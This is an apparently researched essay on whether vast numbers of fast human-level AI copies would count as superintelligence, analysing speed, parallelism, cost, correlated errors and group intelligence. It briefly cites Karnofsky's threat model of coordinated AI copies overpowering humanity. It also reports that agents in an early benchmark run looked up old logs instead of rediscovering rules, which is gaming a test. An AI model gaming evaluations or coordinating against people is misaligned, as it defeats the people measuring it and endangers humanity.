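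The economist Robin Hanson gave a more specific version of this argument in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and simulating its cells on a computer. Ems would satisfy the premise about human-level ability without anyone understanding how intelligence works. They would also close the gap between typical people and experts, because employers would copy the best workers. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. A busy em could split off a copy for a few hours' work and then end or retire it. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the AI systems of 2026 are built by training neural networks instead.

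Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the funder Open Philanthropy, relied on numbers alone in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The AI in this essay can do anything that a person working remotely can do, at about human speed. Training it takes much more computing than running it, so whoever trains it already owns enough computers to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy:

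10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky wanted to show that such a population could overpower humanity if it tried. He assumes that the copies coordinate and suggests that they could email each other, but says little else about how they would do it.

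Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. They can work separately or together, perhaps with some groups trained further as specialists. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so this version of the argument assumes much more than human-level ability. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

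Genewein and colleagues come closest to the argument listed above. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than it did at first, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to ASI. They expect such groups to have some advantages over human organisations. For example, an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of managers. They leave open whether such groups could handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

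### What the copies have to beat

The target is Genewein and colleagues' test for ASI, which is to outperform tens of thousands of experts given ten years to work on one problem. The ASI should need only about a tenth of that time, and the experts are limited to the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without that limit, people with newer technology might pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

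Suppose there are 30,000 experts. In ten years they put in this much work:

30,000 × 10 = 300,000 person-years

The machines have one year. If each copy works 50 times as fast as an expert, and no effort goes to waste, the number of copies needed to match the experts is:

300,000 ÷ 50 = 6,000

A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a copy could work all of them, which would reduce the number to about 1,400. The calculations below ignore this advantage. The assumption that no effort is wasted is a bigger problem, because real organisations waste a lot of it.

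### Serial work and Amdahl's law

Some steps in a project have to wait for others, and extra workers can't shorten them. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much this limits the benefit of adding processors, and the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, five of them spent on serial steps. N workers can share the other 95, so they need 5 + 95/N days. Ten workers finish in 14.5 days and a hundred in about six, but no number of workers can finish in under five.

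If s is the serial share of the work, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up from N workers = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, this approaches 1/s. With 5% serial work, the greatest possible speed-up is 20-fold.

This problem doesn't defeat the lower bound, because the human organisation has it too. The 6,000 copies would get through the work only about 20 times as fast as one copy, and the 30,000 experts only about 20 times as fast as one expert. In ten years, the experts would finish a job that one person could do in 200. But each copy is 50 times as fast as an expert, which shortens the serial steps as well, so all 6,000 would finish the same job in about ten weeks. Five copies would be enough to finish it within a year.

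A serial share of 5% would leave nearly all the staff of an organisation this large idle nearly all the time, which isn't realistic. If serial steps instead take up five of the ten years, and everyone is busy for the other five, the serial share is only about one part in 30,000. Then 6,000 copies at 50 times human speed would finish the serial steps in about five weeks and the shared work in six months, still well within the year. However, faster thinking doesn't shorten a serial step that consists of waiting for an experiment.

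Fields differ in how much of their work must be done in sequence. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so different groups could pursue them at the same time.

Amdahl's law also overstates the speedup when workers can't divide the shared part evenly or when dividing it adds work. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a system for running small language models as agents, explains that a parallel job takes as long as its slowest agent, plus the time to coordinate the agents and combine their answers. If four subtasks take 10 minutes each and a fifth takes 60, one agent needs 100 minutes and five agents need at least 60, so five times as many workers make the job less than 1.7 times as fast. The method in *SquidAgent* (2026) also accounts for the extra work of repeating other agents' exploration and reconciling their results. It runs subtasks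 in parallel only where the expected saving is larger than this extra work.

### The parallel penalty

Even when work splits well, twice as many workers rarely get twice as much done. Researchers duplicate each other's efforts and spend time coordinating. Economists represent this loss with an exponent, λ (the Greek letter lambda), in a formula for research progress that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord gives it as:

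rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ in the term L^λ sets the parallel penalty. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. At 0.5, 10,000 copies make only 100 times as much progress as one copy.

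The value of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true value probably differs between kinds of work. AI agents do show some penalty. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that when agents worked independently and only the best attempt counted, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100.

The penalty applies to the human experts too. With λ at 0.5, all 30,000 of them do the work of only 173. The number of copies needed to match ten years of this work in one year is:

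30,000 × (10 ÷ speed)^(1/λ)

Here speed means how many times faster than a person each copy works. The results are:

| Speed of each copy | Copies needed without a penalty | Copies needed with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10 times | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 times | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| 100 times | 3,000 | 300 |

At ten times human speed, each copy does ten years' work in one year, so matching the experts takes an equal number of copies and the penalty cancels out. Slower copies have to outnumber the experts, so they lose more to the penalty. Faster copies can match the experts with a smaller group, which loses less.

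The same method shows how much the earlier versions of the argument depend on numbers. This table gives the work each imagined population would do in a year, as a multiple of what the 30,000 experts do in ten:

| Version | Without a penalty | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes: 300 million copies at human speed | 1,000 | 10 |
| Amodei, 2024: a million copies at 10 times human speed | 33 | 6 |
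| Amodei, 2026: 50 million copies at 10 times human speed | 1,700 | 41 |

Karnofsky's version loses the most, but all three still pass. This supports the argument a little, but not much, because the formula assumes that one exponent applies to groups thousands of times larger than any research organisation. A group of 300 million might do much worse than the formula predicts, or it might do better if copies with the same goals and shared memories get in each other's way less than people do.

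The result also depends on whether the exponent applies to speed. When Ord uses the formula for AI, L is total AI labour, which he calculates as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a copy that runs 50 times as fast counts as 50 units of labour, the exponent reduces its contribution to that of about seven people. The 6,000 fast copies then do the work of only 548 people, and in a year they do less than a third of what the experts do in ten. This seems too pessimistic, because the exponent represents the problems of many researchers working at the same time, and running researchers faster doesn't increase their number. Putting all the labour under one exponent makes sense only when extra computing power goes into more copies rather than faster ones.

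### Why speed loses less than numbers

A fast worker can do a team's work by doing each person's job in turn, but a team can't always do a fast worker's job, because some jobs can't be divided among people working at the same time. The introductory site AISafety.info points out that no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move.

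A larger group also has to communicate more. A group of 30,000 people contains about 450 million pairs, and a group of 1,200 contains about 720,000. Organisations avoid most of this communication through managers and departments, but information then has to pass through more people. A single fast worker already knows what it did yesterday and why.

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A group may still have an advantage because its people have different knowledge and approaches. The guide's answer is that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. That works only if the system can change its approach, and a range of approaches is harder to guarantee with one mind than with a varied group.

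Hanson's assumptions make the advantage of speed easy to calculate. In *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. An owner whose hardware could run 300,000 copies at human speed could therefore choose fewer, faster ones instead. With λ at 0.5, and no penalty on speed, the choices compare like this:

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Equivalent number of people |
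|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Human speed | about 550 |
| 6,000 | 50 times | about 3,900 |
| 300 | 1,000 times | about 17,000 |

It would be best to run as few copies as possible, each as fast as possible. In practice, increasing speed is harder than adding copies. More copies only require more chips, but making one copy faster means speeding up every step of its computation, or spreading it over more chips that then have to exchange data. With existing models, a chip that answers each user faster usually serves fewer users at once, so each word costs more. Running more copies can also slow each one down, because agents that share one loaded model compete for the same hardware, as *EffGen* notes.

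Speed alone isn't enough for the largest jobs either. One copy running at 50 times human speed would need 6,000 years to do 300,000 person-years of work. A fast mind also has to wait for slower software and for any people it works with. The lower bound is therefore strongest when it assumes a moderate number of fast copies, and weakest when it assumes a vast number of slow ones.

### Could anyone afford to run the copies?

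All this assumes that someone can pay for the copies. At $200,000 a year per human expert, 300,000 person-years of work would cost $60 billion. If the same work from human-level AI cost much more than that, the lower bound would have no practical use, even though it would still be true in principle.

The worry has a basis in recent history. When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, the most expensive setting used thousands of dollars' worth of computing per puzzle on a reasoning test. Ord told 80,000 Hours that paying a person to solve one of these puzzles would cost less than $5. At $3,000 per hour of expert work, 300,000 person-years would cost about $1.8 trillion.

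By 2026, prices for useful work were far lower. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) measured what coding agents cost on a set of test tasks. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.7 cost $2.81 and took 9.6 minutes per task on average, or about $17.60 an hour. It used its software tools about once every ten seconds. At that price, running one copy day and night for a year costs about $154,000. The total cost of the test then depends on how fast the copies are compared with experts:

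| Speed of each copy | Copies, without a parallel penalty | Cost for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 6,000 | $0.9 billion |
| 10 times | 30,000 | $4.6 billion |
| Human speed | 300,000 | $46 billion |

Even the most expensive of these costs less than the $60 billion for human experts. With λ at 0.5, though, copies at human speed would cost about $460 billion, because the owner would need three million of them. The table also shows only the cost of running a model of this kind. The agent averaged about 0.5 out of 1 on the test tasks, so it can't yet replace a human expert on a ten-year research problem, and a system that could might cost much more per hour.

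The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. They also cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell even faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one and 13 a year in another. Even if a human-level AI cost $3,000 an hour at first, the fourfold rate would bring it down to an expert's $100 an hour in about two and a half years.

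But the most advanced work may be getting more expensive at the same time. Ord objects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that graphs showing AI completing ever longer tasks leave out what the work costs. According to a summary of the essay in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that cost may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks. Both trends can be real, because the price of a fixed ability can fall while the price of the best ability available rises. Together they suggest that the first human-level AI may be expensive, and that the same level of ability will then become much cheaper.

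There also has to be enough hardware. The number of copies in Karnofsky's calculation depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. The earlier estimate for the largest training runs of 2026 was 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well below Karnofsky's 10³⁰. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would run about 1.3 million copies for a year, still more than enough for 300,000 person-years. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power, there would be only about 1,300 copies.

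This could easily happen, because developers increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning increases the computation needed to run a model without necessarily increasing the computation needed to train it, so the computers that trained it can run fewer copies. More efficient training has a similar effect, because a company that needs fewer computers for training has fewer available to run copies afterwards.

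Growth in computing could make up for such a shortage within a few years. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the number of AI copies could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,300 copies would become about 800,000 in two years. High running costs would then only delay the lower bound, unless growth in computing slowed or the most demanding work kept requiring larger models.

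## Whether speed and numbers can replace better thinking

Running many fast copies of a mind provides more thinking time, but it doesn't change how each copy thinks. The argument for a lower bound relies only on speed and numbers. If some problems need better thinking, many fast human-level copies might never solve them.

### The sped-up chicken

A chicken's brain wouldn't do mathematics even if it ran 10,000 times faster. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the same point about a dog in a 1993 essay, doubting that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

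A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a person has about 86 billion, so a chicken sped up 10,000 times would have roughly as much neural activity as 25 people. It still couldn't do mathematics, and neither could 10,000 ordinary chickens, which would have the same total activity.

The usual reply is that people get more out of extra time than chickens do, because they can write things down, learn new methods and build tools. The theory of computation makes the point about writing precise. A device with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, so without outside input it must eventually stop or repeat, however fast it runs. Writing on paper removes this limit, as long as more paper can be added when needed. Few people can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who remembers the method can do it on paper with 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition.

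Paper only helps someone who has ideas worth writing down, though. Suppose a mind has a chance p of finding the key idea in each year of work, and each year is a fresh attempt. Its chance of finding the idea within T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

In the earlier example, 6,000 copies at 50 times human speed did 300,000 years of work in one year. If p is one in 10,000, they will almost certainly find the idea. If p is one in a trillion, their chance is about one in three million. If p is zero, as it presumably is for a chicken and calculus, extra time makes no difference. The disagreement is therefore about whether a human-level mind's chance of finding some important ideas is zero or effectively zero.

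### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist behind the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, thinks no such ideas exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. He compares them to universal computers, which can all run the same programs given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold, with people above it and animals below. Minds above the threshold can differ only in knowledge, speed and memory, and people can use computers to increase their speed and memory.

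On this view, there is no level of thought above the human one, so Bostrom's quality superintelligence doesn't exist as a separate form. Enough fast copies of a human-level mind could understand everything any machine could. But Deutsch has long argued that building such a mind will first require a philosophical breakthrough, so copies of an existing AI model might not qualify.

However, universality only describes what is possible with unlimited time. For a 3-SAT problem with 200 variables, trying every setting takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as many steps as the 1985 method described earlier. Both methods eventually solve every case, so neither is on a higher level in Deutsch's sense, but no realistic increase in speed would let the slower one match the faster one. If one way of thinking can be better than another by anything close to this factor, quality superintelligence is possible in practice,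 even if Deutsch is right about what is possible with unlimited time.

The threshold is also less certain for minds than for computers. Turing proved that universal computers exist, but nobody has proved that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything.

### Chollet's optimum

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. He has since argued that this efficiency has an optimum, and that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements are small. He thinks intelligent people are close to the optimum but not at it, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

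In a 2017 essay, Chollet also argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. People 20,000 years ago had no algebra, though their brains were probably about as good as ours.

If Chollet is right, better thinking can add little, and most of the gains above the human level must come from speed, memory and accumulated knowledge. The lower bound would then be close to the best that machines could do. But a million copies would waste most of their advantage unless they built on one another's work, and for that they would need something like a civilisation, with shared records, tools and ways to test each other's claims.

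Solomonoff's theory supports the idea that learning from data has an optimum, but nobody has measured how close people are to it. The comparison with a nearly round ball assumes they are close.

Chess also shows that a system can be very capable without learning efficiently. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. By Chollet's definition, AlphaZero is a much less intelligent learner than a person, yet it plays far better. Speed made up for inefficient learning because the program could play practice games very quickly. Speed would help less in a field where each attempt takes a month in a laboratory.

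### Apes, people and better kinds of thinking

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe there are better kinds of thinking than ours. One reason is that people differ so little biologically from other apes. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same general design. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution. Yet people build spacecraft, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If such a small change made so much difference, another one might too. Evolution also had to work within limits that don't apply to machines, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy people could get from food.

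Deutsch can accept all these facts and explain them with a threshold that evolution crossed only once. Some evidence supports this explanation. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning from others. Perhaps people have science mainly because they can build on each other's ideas, and a second biological step of the same size would add much less.

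Differences among people are better evidence, because everyone involved is already above any such threshold. Human brains are very similar, but some people produce mathematics that most others couldn't produce in a lifetime. In a long-running American study of people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about age 13, the top quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter. Greater ability therefore still helps well above the average. But Deutsch could attribute the differences to knowledge and interests, and nobody can test what an average person would achieve with a thousand years of study.

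*Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom also compares people with and without a particular mental ability. People with face blindness, for example, may be highly intelligent but unable to recognise a friend's face. There may be equally useful abilities that no human has, and nobody would notice they were missing. The example also gives some support to the other side, because people with face blindness often recognise friends by their hair, voice or walk, which shows that extra effort can partly replace a missing ability.

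If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, the best possible machine could be far more capable than a vast number of fast copies of a human-level mind. Differences in ability among people make this seem more likely than not, although nobody knows how large the gap would be. None of these views refutes the lower bound, which assumes only minds that think as well as people.

Existing AI models may not benefit from extra time as much as people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that the assumptions built into a learning system make it more efficient but can limit what it learns. A program that can only fit straight lines to data will never learn a curve, however long it runs. They add that as today's models get more computing power to think about a problem, their performance levels off fairly soon. Extra time would therefore help copies of such a model more than it would help the chicken, but less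 than it would help the person.

### Learning and memory during long work

Someone who spends ten years on a problem learns a great deal. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters after training, so while it works it can learn only from the text in its context window, which serves as its short-term memory. Some models have a window of about a million tokens. At 80 tokens a second, a model would fill that window with its own writing in three and a half hours, and running it faster would only fill the window sooner. In a year it would write 2.5 billion tokens, enough to fill the window 2,500 times.

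One solution is to keep notes outside the model. Genewein and colleagues describe search systems that give a model a practically unlimited memory that it can update. This works well when the work itself is a good record. The agents that translated the Bun program, for example, could always look at the code they had already written and run tests on it. But notes contain only what their writer managed to put into words, so a model that depends on them starts each session without whatever earlier sessions learned but didn't write down.

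The other solution is continual learning, or updating the model itself as it works. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores many things in the same parameters, so training it on something new can damage what it learned earlier.

Experiments on small models in 2025 made some progress. Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all its parameters, but by 11% when they updated just the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. It learned the new facts equally well both ways. At MIT, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes and train on them. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47%, but repeated updates gradually damaged what it had learned earlier.

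Continual learning is still an open problem in 2026. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers broadly agree current methods aren't enough for human-level AGI, and that continual learning is one of the missing capabilities. Genewein and colleagues think developers may be able to add it to existing methods without replacing them. Until that happens, the lower bound is better supported for projects that leave good written records than for those that depend on skills learned on the job.

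Copies would have a large advantage over people if continual learning worked well. Identical models can share changes to their parameters directly, and a developer can replay the experience of many copies to train a specialist. If a thousand copies each worked for a week and shared everything they learned, each could in principle gain 19 years of experience, though in practice much of it would overlap.

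### Uncorrected errors

Long projects also require reliability. Suppose each step has a chance e of a fatal error that nobody notices. The chance of getting through n steps without one is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

A copy that makes an error in one step out of a thousand, on average, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly and about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000. If checks catch and correct 99% of the errors, its chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly rises to 90%. Speed doesn't change these figures, because a faster copy makes the same number of errors per step.

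Computer-checked proofs and software tests make long projects much safer, but in business strategy or medicine, a mistake may not show for years. Copies of an AI system can check each other's work, but a checker that shares the author's misconceptions will approve the same mistakes.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose n judges estimate some quantity, and a manager takes the average. Each judge's error has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) between any two judges' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then:

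σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about ten. Adding more copies hardly helps:

| Number of copies | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
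| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

A group of copies is never worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, however large the group, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten judges. The true correlation may be higher, because copies of one model have had the same training, and even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers.

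The formula applies to averaging judgements, which is only one way of using copies. A thousand copies that each translate a different file still do the work of a thousand translators.

Similarity can also hurt when the copies are searching for a solution that a computer can check. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, a thousand copies will almost certainly solve it. But suppose the 1% is an average over many problems, and each copy has a 10% chance at one problem in ten and no chance at the rest. Then a thousand copies, or even a million, will solve only a tenth of the problems.

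Owners can make copies more varied by giving them different instructions, training or source material. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in existing AI groups is often superficial, and that most of the gains come from working in parallel. Continual learning can also reduce variety, because copies that share everything they learn become more alike. A sensible owner would probably share facts and tools widely but keep some groups of copies separate, so that they develop different approaches.

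### Can AI form new concepts?

Variety among copies won't help if none can form an idea that people haven't already had. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, and they might only be able to recombine the concepts they find there. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. If the barrier is real, a single AI might never think better than people, and any superhuman ability would come from speed, memory and numbers. The lower bound assumes only those advantages, so it could still largely hold, failing only for work that requires new concepts.

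To illustrate, they imagine a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reach general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right, but no single person could have done it either. The work took more than two centuries and many new experiments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the fairer test of giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said that AI clearly couldn't pass it.

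Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that physical states count as symbols only if a conscious being interprets them that way, so manipulating symbols can't create consciousness. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, traces this argument back to earlier critics of AI such as the philosopher John Searle. Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't establish the abstraction barrier. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet, a simulated proof is still a proof, so a machine could produce a useful new definition without being conscious.

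*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a more practical case, using Einstein's discovery of general relativity. Einstein started from a thought experiment, which suggested that acceleration and gravity have the same effects, rather than from patterns in data. Newton's theory already fitted the observations, apart from Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct.

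Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack a way to choose new assumptions, as Einstein did for general relativity, and proposes training them with realistic simulations of the physical world. Zahavy accepts that an AI could do much of the rest of Einstein's work. It could detect the conflict between Newton's theory and the theory of electromagnetism, and it could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even have found the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years after he and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913 and rejected them.

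The argument describes well how Einstein worked, but it doesn't show that his way was the only way to find the theory. It is also about language models, so a different kind of machine might not have the same limit.

AlphaZero is evidence against a barrier that applies to all computation. It learned chess without human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind later extracted chess concepts from it that were absent from human play, and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. All four then did better on similar positions. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this doesn't show that a machine could discover something like the concept of force from raw observations.

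### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues think AI's achievements so far belong mostly to the first two. An abstraction barrier would rule out the third.

Most of the AI discoveries in mathematics that people have understood fit this description. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 problem about points in the plane. According to Quanta Magazine, it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT used a formula well known in related areas but which nobody had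 thought to try. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts such results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

But recombining known ideas has achieved more than many experts expected. In October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between old ones. If an abstraction barrier exists, much more remained to be discovered below it than people thought.

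New combinations can also lead to new ways of thinking. The mathematician Terence Tao said that ChatGPT's proof had led to "a new way to think about large numbers". Claude improved the best proven estimate of how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. TechSpot reports that Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed, and that 60 copies examined different approaches and checked the work. The many attempts seem to have made up for a small chance of success on each.

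The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, published on 20 November, could contain new concepts without anyone knowing. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and that an attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof has passed several independent computer checks, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

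In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people understanding. A machine can settle a question without giving people understanding, though mathematicians may well prefer proofs that do. To find out whether the AI's Riemann proof contains new concepts, researchers could look for definitions that many of its steps rely on and that don't appear in human mathematics.

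The proof doesn't settle the disagreement with Deutsch either. At one line a minute, a person working full-time could read the code in about 140 years, so a lack of time and memory might be the only obstacle to understanding it. Finding a short version that mathematicians can follow would fit Deutsch's view, but if they never find one, he could still say that they need more time.

Mathematics is also a poor test of whether a machine can form concepts from observation, because its problems are already stated precisely. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has designed a more direct test, the Albert Benchmark, in which AI agents must work out the hidden rules of a simulated world by experiment. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. A test of discovery has to prevent this, although copies that share a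 project should use each other's records.

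## Evidence from groups of people

The lower bound assumes that many human-level minds can achieve more together than one could alone. People are the only human-level minds that researchers have studied at length, and psychologists have compared groups of people with individuals for about a century.

### Do groups beat individuals?

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews seven studies of group performance, published between 1924 and 2015. Groups mostly did better than individuals. They solved mazes faster and with fewer false moves, and the average of a group's guesses about an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses. But groups were no better than individuals at making crossword puzzles, and in a game like "twenty questions", groups of four did no better than pairs.

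AI Impacts calls its review incomplete, and the review does not settle how much better than one person a large organisation can be. AI Impacts also warns that human groups are a limited guide to AI, partly because nobody can split a person's mind into parts and rearrange them.

Some of the older studies also have a statistical problem. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave a river-crossing puzzle to 21 individuals and five groups of four. Three individuals solved it (14%), and so did three groups (60%). But a group of four has four chances to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If each person's chance is 3/21, the chance that at least one of four people working separately succeeds is:

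1 − (18/21)⁴ = 46%

With only five groups, 60% is hardly different from 46%. On a second puzzle, no individual succeeded but three groups did, which is harder to explain this way. Shaw also found that the person who rejected a wrong suggestion in a group was usually not the one who had made it.

Modern studies therefore compare each real group with a "nominal group" of the same number of people who worked alone. In the largest comparison across tasks, *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) gave 20 tasks to 1,231 people, who worked alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat its best member in only five. Depending on the task and its difficulty, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

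The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could check that an answer was correct. Groups did well at unscrambling words, because everyone could see when someone had found the right word. They did badly at moral dilemmas and at writing advertisements, where members could argue about which answer was best without settling it. Groups also had an advantage on tasks with clearly separate parts.

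Beating the best individual is harder than beating an average one, and it is the more relevant test for copies of a human-level mind because an owner can copy the best worker.

### Is there such a thing as group intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next factor for 18%. A second study, of 152 groups, gave almost the same result.

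Each group in the first study then played checkers against a computer. The groups' c scores correlated with their results at 0.52, while their members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which could easily have been chance. Across both studies, groups had higher c scores if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower scores if a few people did most of the talking.

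These results compare groups with one another, so a high c score doesn't show that a group is more intelligent than a person. The experiments also weren't well suited to detecting the effect of individual ability, because average IQ varies much less between groups than IQ does between people. If people's IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the average IQs of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7.

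Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the data and disputed that a general factor exists. Credé told the World Economic Forum, in *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), that group performance depends on too many things, such as leadership and communication, for one factor to predict it. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

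By late 2019, Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the collective intelligence factor, c, every time they tried, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. One of the failures involved groups that communicated by computer, as AI copies would. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for c, but Woolley was again a co-author. It also found that how a group worked together predicted c better than its members' skills did. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) also used data from 22 studies of 1,356 groups, and divided c into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

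*High-performing teams* reports two meta-analyses in which a group's performance on a separate task had a correlation of 0.26 with c and 0.06 with its members' average IQ, but the second figure came from only five samples. Three older meta-analyses, which included workplace teams, had put the correlation for average IQ at about 0.28. So members' ability probably matters more than the 2010 study suggested, and c may be real only for some kinds of task. A thousand copies could still plausibly perform very differently depending on how their owner organises them.

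### Forecasting teams

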